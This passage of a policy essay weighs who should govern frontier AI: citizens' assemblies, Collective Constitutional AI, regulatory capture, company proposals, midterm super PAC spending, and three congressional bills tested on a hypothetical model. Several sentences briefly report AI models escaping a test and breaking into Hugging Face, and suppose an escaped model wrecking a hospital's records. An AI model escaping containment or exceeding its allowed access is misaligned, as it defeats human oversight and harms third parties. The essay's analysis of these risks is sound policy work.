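Advocates don't pass that test either. The statement's website names 92 people, of whom ten list a connection with Harvard and none is listed as a nurse, a truck driver or a call-centre worker. That matters less for a petition, which binds nobody, than it would for a seat on a licensing board. If CAIS could block a model's release, the people affected could not vote Hendrycks out, whether they were a software developer who lost her business as a result or a patient waiting for a medicine that the model might have helped to find. Estlund's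 point that knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to rule applies to a professor of ethics as much as to an engineer.

An advocate might reply that the companies and agencies already have plenty of power, so a few seats for their critics would only balance that power. This is a convincing argument for a right to be heard, to see the test results and to challenge a decision in court, because none of those rights lets an advocate impose a risk or a loss on anyone else. A veto needs a better justification than balance because it does let an advocate impose them.

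In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) proposes basing the advocates' authority on institutions that people already trust. Public libraries, union locals and congregations would run their own small AI systems under rules set by local boards. She doesn't want universities in charge because they increasingly depend on AI companies for computing power. A founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost between $1 billion and $1.5 billion over three years, which she thinks philanthropists could pay. A library board is closer to its users than CAIS is to the public, but its rules would apply only to the library's system, not to a company whose agents break out of a test.

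A more direct approach is to ask the public instead of the people who speak for it. Polls do this cheaply, but they collect first reactions to questions most people have had no reason to think about. A citizens' assembly gives a smaller group the time and information to make up their minds.

### How a citizens' assembly works

Climate Assembly UK, which Parliament commissioned in 2019, is a typical example. The organisers posted invitations to 30,000 random addresses, and about 1,700 people volunteered. A computer then picked 110 of them at random, using quotas so that the group matched the country in age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. The members met over several weekends in early 2020, and the organisers paid them for their time and covered their expenses.

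At the start of an assembly, experts and campaigners with opposing views normally give short talks, and the members question them. The members then discuss the evidence at small tables, where a trained facilitator keeps the loudest person from taking over. Towards the end they write recommendations and vote on them. The organisers publish the results, and the body that asked for the assembly is supposed to respond.

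Only about one in seventeen of the British invitations produced a volunteer. This is the weak point of the draw, because people who care about a subject are more likely to come. Suppose that a third of the public is deeply worried about AI, and that 10% of them accept an invitation, compared with 5% of everyone else. Every 300 invitations would then produce ten worried volunteers and ten others, so a third of the public would become half of the volunteers. Quotas for age and region won't correct this. The British organisers also asked people how concerned they were about climate change and set a quota for that, and an assembly on AI could do the same for concern about AI.

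An assembly is also too small for a close vote to show reliably which side the whole country would take after the same discussions. With 100 members drawn perfectly at random, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 is only weak evidence, though 80 to 20 would be strong evidence.

Citizens' assemblies have had the most effect when someone with power agreed in advance to act. Ireland's parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2017 the members recommended changing it. A parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and in 2018 voters approved the change by 66% to 34%. France's climate convention had less effect. President Macron promised its 150 members that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The members graded the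 government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, carried out *Collective Constitutional AI*, the best-known attempt to involve the public in a frontier company's rules. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using these principles. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and those choices become training data. Researchers can therefore change the model's behaviour by changing the list.

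Anthropic and its partner recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex, income and region. On a website called Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. They could also add their own statements for others to vote on. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so a typical participant voted on about 3% of the statements.

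The researchers chose statements with support across groups, rather than just the most popular ones. Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, and in this case it found two. It scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants. A statement that 90% of the large group and 20% of the small group support has 76% support overall, but its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 60% of each group supports is less popular overall but scores higher, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This scoring protects a minority from principles it strongly dislikes. It also tends to remove the most contested questions. For example, the participants split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the final list didn't take a side.

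The researchers turned the winning statements into 75 principles, about half of which overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one small model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social characteristics in a standard test, including age, race and disability.

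So the fear that public input would make the product worse proved unfounded, at least for a small model in 2023. But the participants had much less control than you might expect from the name. They had to know something about AI to take part, and they voted alone, without hearing evidence or debating each other. Anthropic's staff decided which statements were off topic, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest in a form suited to training. Most importantly, Anthropic decided what to do with the result, and it didn't adopt the public's list for its commercial models. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

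The question participants answered was also more about how an AI should behave than about safety. They could say that an AI should be honest or impartial, but nobody asked them how much biological risk was acceptable or whether Anthropic should release a model that had failed a test.

### Later trials

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank its models' answers to difficult requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI found that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, it changed some passages and left others as they were. OpenAI consulted a wider group than Anthropic had, but it also kept the final decision for itself.

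The county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used the same software as Taiwan to ask residents an open question about the area's next 25 years. According to Stanger, nearly 8,000 of about 150,000 people took part and submitted some 4,000 ideas. That is an impressive turnout for local planning, but residents chose whether to take part, so the most enthusiastic probably had the most influence.

Taiwan's government went further in 2024, consulting the public when fake celebrity videos were luring people into investment scams. The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent invitations by text message to random people and chose a group of 447 that matched the population to discuss online what platforms should have to do. Stanger reports that support for making platforms reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after participants considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect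 and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government put rules on fraudulent advertisements and deepfakes into law.

The drop of 27.5 points is a good reason to prefer deliberation to a poll, because people changed their minds about a measure that sounds attractive and that many advocates support. Unlike the participants in the American companies' exercises, Taiwan's citizens also had a government that was ready to write their conclusions into binding rules. Stanger contrasts this with Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts on which the company spent more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting the board. He could do so because the company had created the board and decided what it could review.

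Frontier AI is a harder subject for an assembly than scam advertisements. Members would need to understand the risks, and some of the evidence is secret. Companies also release new models every few months, too often for members to meet for six weekends before each release. An assembly could instead spend a few months deciding how large a chance of a catastrophic cyberattack the country should accept in return for better medicines and cheaper software. Experts could then test models against that limit. Members wouldn't need to see classified test questions, because the limit depends on how much risk Americans are willing to accept.

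## Whether companies would control their own regulator

A citizens' assembly could decide how much risk the country should accept, but a regulator would have to hold the companies to that limit for years after the assembly ended. Many sceptics expect the companies to end up steering the regulator instead, which economists call regulatory capture.

The classic account is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry", which uses it to keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let in a new major carrier since 1938.

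This happens because a few companies care a lot about a rule while everyone else cares a little. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five companies $200 million each and costs 250 million adults $8 each in expected harm. The country loses $2 billion while the companies gain $1 billion. Each company would spend $10 million lobbying for the weak rule, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $8. This imbalance has the most effect on rules the public ignores, and Americans are now paying attention to AI.

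People also use "capture" loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who applies it to any process by which "special interests affect state intervention". By that standard, the Center for AI Safety would count as having captured the California legislature when its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Policy must have shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have deliberately caused the shift. A critic therefore has to say what the public interest required and show that the companies caused the change, rather than, for example, a president who already disliked regulation. Both are difficult, but without them, calling a rule "capture" means little more than that the speaker dislikes it. The test covers weak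 rules as well as strict ones that shut out competitors.

### Learning from companies without obeying them

Any regulator of frontier AI would get much of its knowledge from the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to dominant technology firms, which have their own interests. It cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, who argues that AI regulators are especially prone to capture by the industry because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

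An agency can depend on companies for information without being captured by them. If an Anthropic engineer shows CAISI, the federal testing centre, that every new model now passes its biology test, CAISI should write a harder test. It would be captured if it raised its danger threshold because Anthropic wanted to launch in the spring, even if the engineer presented equally impressive data. An agency can protect itself by checking what companies tell it with someone who has nothing to gain.

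Companies can influence a regulator through money, jobs, information and the agenda. People move between AI companies and government in both directions. Paul Christiano, who had led work on AI alignment at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) in 2024, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move is evidence of wrongdoing, since few people outside the companies understand the models.

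Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials think about. Google, for example, has proposed a special regulator for frontier dangers such as cyberattacks, but would leave everyday products such as chatbots mostly to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that by dividing AI this way, Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". The division is sensible in some ways, but a senator who adopts it may never ask whether chatbots also need a new regulator.

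The best early evidence on these channels is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. These counts reflect what experts had noticed and don't measure how much any channel changed policy. The interviews also predate the industry's first big spending on congressional elections.

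Better evidence on information comes from other industries. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. Businesses may simply have sent better evidence. That would be an innocent explanation for any one rule, but the rules as a whole would still be based largely on what companies chose to submit.

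Since 2024, money has been the easiest channel of company influence to measure. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but that covered all its lobbying, not just AI.

### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 shows how hard the stricter test is to apply. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill in 2024. OpenAI and several California Democrats in Congress argued that Congress, not a state, should handle the matter. Nancy Pelosi, whose district covers most of San Francisco, called the bill ill-informed.

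Anthropic asked for amendments instead. In July it objected to a new state agency for frontier models and to the state's power to penalise companies before any harm occurred. In August, legislators dropped the agency and greatly narrowed that power. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", the closest Anthropic came to endorsing it. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

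Newsom vetoed it. He said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The August amendments meet the second half of the test, since legislators made them largely in response to Anthropic's letter. It is less clear whether they moved the bill away from the public interest. Supporters of early enforcement think they did, but the changes may also have helped a bill with powerful opponents to pass. For the veto, the companies' influence is harder to establish than the harm to the public. Anyone who thought SB 1047 was a good bill will say that the public lost, but Newsom had heard from members of Congress and academics as well as from companies, and nobody outside his office can say who persuaded him.

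Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. Their advice led to SB 53, which he signed a year later. It requires companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Companies found it much easier to accept than the bill it replaced.

### What five companies ask for

Anthropic now wants a public agency that can act before any harm has occurred, which is close to what it objected to in 2024, though at the federal level. Its rivals have also published plans. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them, four from the summer of 2026 and Microsoft's from 2023.

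| Company | What would happen before a release | How the company would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency could block a dangerous model, within limits | Rivals would have to do work that Anthropic already does |
| OpenAI | CAISI would have to test the model but could not block it | OpenAI would keep the final decision and face one national rule |
| Google | Developers would certify themselves to an industry-funded body | Companies would sit on the board, and audits would be confidential |
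| Microsoft | A regulator would license the model and the data center | Licences favour companies that already have both |
| Meta | No formal review, but officials could see models during training | Meta would face no delay and could release open models freely |

Anthropic's request is the strictest of the four recent ones, but it is less strict than it sounds. Amodei writes that government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous releases. Anthropic's detailed plan (2026), published in June, offers legislators several ways to do this, one of which would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could step in only if a company had failed to publish a required report, if the outside evaluation was inadequate, or if the company or its evaluator had itself found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under that option, if Anthropic and its evaluator both thought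 a model was acceptable but the agency's scientists thought it could help somebody start a pandemic, the agency would have to allow the release.

The plan would exempt most small companies. It covers a developer only if its models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds are evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork, although they would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model.

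OpenAI has moved away from supporting a regulator that could block models. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that he would create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke the rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compulsory, but CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

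The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If five developers each released a model every three months, CAISI would have to pay for 20 evaluations a year. Its present budget would allow $500,000 for each if it spent money on nothing else. OpenAI asks Congress to give CAISI more money and better pay for its staff, but under this plan, any company that wanted to avoid a thorough test would benefit if Congress refused.

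In September, OpenAI's chief lobbyist called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. But *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) doesn't say who could order a company to slow or stop.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) offers a good solution to CAISI's budget problem, because an industry-funded body could pay its staff what the companies pay theirs. But companies could respond to an auditor's findings before the report was final, and the public would never see the report. Some secrecy makes sense, since a report might describe how to steal a model, but it would also make capture very hard to detect.

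Microsoft's licensing proposal is the closest to what Stigler described. A company that already has licensed data centers could decide whether to rent them to newcomers. But licensing is also the only one of the five proposals that clearly gives a public authority the final decision. It could keep out reckless developers or inconvenient competitors, depending on who wrote the criteria.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks a reviewer with too much power is itself a danger. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that a few experts should decide what is best for humanity. He also argues that even a month's delay could put American leadership at risk. Instead of a formal review, he would send technical staff and partly trained models to the government during training. Officials might learn more that way than from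 a finished model, but they would have no fixed moment at which to object.

Meta releases some of its models for anyone to download and customise. TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) notes that light rules for such models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's own independent board would approve the safety criteria for its releases. Meta's previous independent board, the Oversight Board, had no say when Zuckerberg rewrote the company's rules on speech.

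A company's gain from its own proposal is a poor reason to reject it, since no company will ask for a rule it can't live with. Four of the plans share a more worrying gap. None of the 2026 proposals clearly lets a public agency stop a model that the agency itself has tested and considers too dangerous. Anthropic's comes closest, because it suggests that a government agency could one day take over the independent evaluations.

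### Cohere's complaint

Smaller companies also have reasons to worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in September that a few dominant firms were using fear to write the rules for everyone else. He called them a "cartel" and objected that they also wanted competition law relaxed. In its plan, OpenAI does ask for legal certainty that would let developers work together on safety.

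Gomez's best precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms official status as judges of how safe a bond was, without publishing criteria for how others could join them. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. The commission later approved a few more firms, but mergers had brought the number back to three by 2000. Those three later gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

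This is a serious warning about any system in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators, as they mostly do now. It applies less to Anthropic's plan, because Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund. Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere sells AI to banks and defence ministries and would suffer if customers came to think only the leading developers' models were officially safe.

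The federal government has given some grounds for suspicion. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the unpublished testing framework (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

### The money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the argument in the November 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

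Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million himself and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

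The biggest fight was over a seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent but did not get a representative who agreed with it.

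After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

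The money may still have had an effect. A state legislator considering a safety bill now knows that sponsoring it could lead to $8 million of advertising against her in her next campaign. If she works on housing instead, nobody will count the safety bill she didn't write. Public First's money may reassure people who want strict rules, but a representative who owes her seat to Anthropic's allies might also hesitate to vote for an investigation of Anthropic.

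### Influence on the White House

The strongest evidence for capture comes from the White House. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* describes how a mandatory 90-day review of new models became a voluntary 30-day review in the June order, after companies complained that the mandatory review would make the country less competitive. In May, Trump postponed signing an earlier version of the order after a call from David Sacks on the morning of the ceremony.

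In August, Trump and Zuckerberg spoke by telephone about a proposed national regulator. One White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. Another person said that Trump had placed the call, and that Zuckerberg asked only for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach. The following month, the idea for the White House accord came out of a conversation involving Zuckerberg, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then drafted it himself. Companies often advise on rules, but the head of a company rarely writes the commitments that he and his competitors will sign.

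So policy moved towards what the companies wanted, and they worked to move it. But Trump had opposed most AI regulation since his first week back in office and may have needed little persuading. A compulsory 90-day delay may also have done the country more harm than good. Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm a month's delay does or how much danger it prevents, so neither Zuckerberg nor his critics can prove their point. This is probably the best American example of capture in frontier AI so far, but a defender of the administration could reasonably contest it.

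### Evidence against the charge

The companies want incompatible things from Congress, and their executives and investors have financed opposing campaigns, so they are less likely to control their regulator together. The regulator could also check one company's claims against another's. If Meta said that a safety test would take six months, for example, Anthropic could point out that it had run the same test in two weeks.

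This check fails when all the companies share an interest. For example, none of them would want unlimited liability for the damage their models do, so a regulator that heard only from developers might never hear the case for it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors. It gives at least as much weight to the risk that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and universities, will press a central AI regulator to protect their own jobs. For instance, a rule that only a licensed lawyer may draft a will could protect clients from a chatbot's mistakes, but it could also protect lawyers from a cheaper competitor, which is the kind of motive Stigler described.

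Legislators have also gone further than most of the companies asked. OpenAI, Google and Meta have not requested anything like the House "kill switch" bill. California's legislature passed four AI bills this year before OpenAI announced its support for them in September, and Lehane admits that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributes the change to the recent jump in AI's abilities, though the bills' passage may also have influenced the company. But the House bill is still far from becoming law, and companies often lobby most effectively late in the process, when the public has stopped paying attention and the debate is about definitions.

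### Keeping a regulator independent

The usual protections against capture are limits on staff moving between the regulator and the industry, funding the industry doesn't control, and open records. Wei and colleagues recommended several measures along these lines, as well as more technical expertise in government and better access for civil society.

Federal law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. They can still advise a company behind the scenes, so Congress could lengthen the ban and extend it to paid advice. But a long ban would make it harder to hire people who can earn much more elsewhere. OpenAI wants experienced researchers to serve "temporary tours of duty" in government, which would bring in expertise quickly. A researcher who expects to return to OpenAI shouldn't judge its models or those of a rival such as Google. She could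 more safely help design the tests and leave the verdicts to permanent staff who own no shares in AI companies.

Federal officials normally may not take part in decisions that affect their own investments, but the White House can grant waivers. It gave Sacks waivers in 2025 so that he could work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some of his holdings. A law setting up an AI regulator could forbid waivers for anyone who decides whether AI models can be released.

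Public funding frees a regulator from asking the industry for money, though companies can still lobby Congress to keep the budget small. A compulsory levy on the companies would be steadier. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and these now cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers and decide faster. But the agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, which gives the companies a regular chance to ask for something in return. Congress could avoid this by setting an AI levy in law that adjusts automatically as the companies grow.

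Open records make the other protections easier to enforce. People who lobby the Federal Communications Commission in person about a pending rule must normally file a public summary within two business days, and an AI regulator could require the same. It could also publish each draft of a standard with the companies' comments, so outsiders could see who prompted each change. Elections need similar rules. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), relaying part of Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

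The public knows about the August call only because two people described it to Politico, and their accounts differ. Congress can't realistically stop a president from talking to chief executives, but it could reduce the influence of those conversations by giving decisions about AI models to an agency that has to publish its reasons. A judge could then ask why the agency had suddenly changed its position.

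## Ways to divide the powers

An agency that has to publish its reasons is easier to keep independent, but it doesn't need to hold all four powers: writing the standard, testing models against it, stopping a release and assigning responsibility for harm.

To compare the designs, suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron in March and wants to sell it in April. Testers have Heron attack 40 simulated company networks. They think a model that gets into more than 10 is too dangerous to release as it stands, and Heron gets into 14. The developer's engineers believe their safeguards will keep criminals from using Heron to break into networks. Today the developer could release Heron anyway, but it would risk angering the White House.

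### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, there were three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to organise the testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ over who does the testing and what a model has to pass.

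The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors in the House are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against federal safety standards before deployment, even to the developer's own staff. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

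Heron's developer couldn't choose a more lenient tester under this design. It could improve its safeguards and ask for another test, but it couldn't overrule the result. Testing before internal use also matters, because OpenAI never meant to release one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. Those models escaped during a test, though, so the government's evaluators would need a test environment that can contain the models they test.

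The government would also have to hire these evaluators. Putting five in each of six companies, at $300,000 a year each in pay and overheads, would cost $9 million a year, nearly all of CAISI's present budget. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day might also grow too close to them to judge the company fairly. To prevent this at American nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most. Seven years is a very long time in AI, but Congress could require evaluators to move every year.

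SAFE would also change who pays for harm by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Heron escaped and wrecked a hospital's records, the hospital wouldn't have to show that anybody at the company intended it. Existing hacking laws are weakest on this question of intent. A criminal using Heron to attack the same hospital is a harder case, because a person would have intended the harm. The hospital might then have to prove that the developer had been careless.

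Under the bill's most unusual power, CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also require them to maintain a specified level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities. For example, CAISI might bar a company from more than doubling the computing power it gives to AI-run research within six months, and an evaluator could check the company's records. Measured growth in capabilities depends on the test. If Heron's successor gets into 28 of the 40 networks, it will score twice as high as Heron, but the model after that can't score above 40, however much better it is.

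A shared limit would slow all the leading American developers together, which one company's pause can't do. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so a senator who worries mainly about China might reject it while accepting every other part of SAFE.

The timetable is a bigger weakness. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if SAFE became law in early January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, and a company that releases a model every three months would have released six by then. Until then, officials could halt a model before there was a finished standard to judge it by. They already do much the same informally, but SAFE would at least give them a statute to act under, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,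 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would provide due process and civil penalties for violations.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers, private bodies separate from the developer, would do the testing. Schiff had earlier praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

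Licensing and a power to block lead to the same result for Heron, because officials have its bad score and will presumably act on it. The results differ when officials reach no decision on a model, for example because the regulator is short of staff. Licensing keeps all such models off the market, even the harmless ones, while a power to block alone lets them go on sale, including any dangerous ones.

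Which mistake is worse depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose waiting costs the public $100 million per model in delayed benefits, and prevents $10 billion of damage when a model is dangerous. If one undecided model in 50 is dangerous, licensing prevents an average of $200 million of damage per model and is worth the delay. If only one in 200 is dangerous, it prevents an average of $50 million, which is less than the delay costs. Nobody knows the true proportion, and it probably rises as models improve, so a country might sensibly begin with a power to block and move to licensing later.

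The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It also relies on independent verifiers, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of it on 19 November. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes an earlier version, under which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and licensed the verifiers. The rules on both were due within 180 days, much sooner than most of SAFE would start.

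Heron might pass in a system like this. If its developer had set a threshold of 20 networks in its own framework, a verifier who checked the company against its own promises would find nothing wrong. The government could still block Heron as dangerous, but the developer would ask why 14 networks were too many when no rule set that limit. Trahan's approach does have an advantage, because a developer can revise its threshold within days, while a federal one might be out of date by the time officials finished writing it. Those quick revisions could also make the threshold weaker.

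None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Republican support therefore matters, and SAFE is the only one of the three that currently has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

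### Independent verifiers

MONITOR and FRONTIER would work only if private testers told the truth about the companies they tested. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies will therefore be choosing auditors while no statute defines who is qualified.

A verifier that Heron's developer has chosen and pays has a reason to find that five of the 14 break-ins shouldn't count, because it would like the developer to renew its contract next year. It might argue that the simulated networks were weaker than real ones, and it might be right.

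Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy for this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

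An AI regulator could copy most of this, and Anthropic's plan already includes random assignment and a common fund. Repeat checks might work even better than they did in Gujarat, because a second verifier can run the same test on the same copy of Heron, while the smoke from a chimney changes before a second inspector arrives.

The shortage of verifiers is harder to fix. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model well. If there were three and one did poor work, the regulator would hesitate to revoke its licence, because the other two couldn't take on its clients. Congress could let government evaluators step in when a verifier does poor work, which would combine SAFE's testers with FRONTIER's. The regulator would also gain some experience of testing, without which it would struggle to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

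### Google's industry body and FINRA

Google would give most of the work to a new body called the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. A developer would certify its own model to FARO before releasing anything "significantly more capable". Established audit firms would then visit once a year. Pielemeier and colleagues explain that the auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process.

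So Heron's developer would have to decide whether to certify a model that had just done badly on a test. If it certified Heron in April and the auditors came in November, the model would have been on sale for seven months before an outsider looked at the paperwork. The auditors would then check whether the company had followed its procedure for assessing cyber risk, but might never check whether the procedure was any good.

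The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, shows how an industry-funded regulator can work. Almost any firm that sells securities to the American public has to join, and members' fees and fines pay for most of FINRA's work. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its punishments. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force knows the arrangement well from chairing the SEC.

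FINRA can afford to do its job. It spends more than $1 billion a year, over a hundred times CAISI's budget, and none of it comes from taxpayers. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record on its website for free.

It has also missed large frauds by its members. Allen Stanford sold investors about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a member firm. A committee that FINRA appointed in 2009 found that FINRA's predecessor hadn't properly followed up credible warnings it received about him years earlier. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, owned a member firm and had sat on the predecessor's board. The SEC, a government agency, missed Madoff too, so public ownership of the regulator alone would not have caught him.

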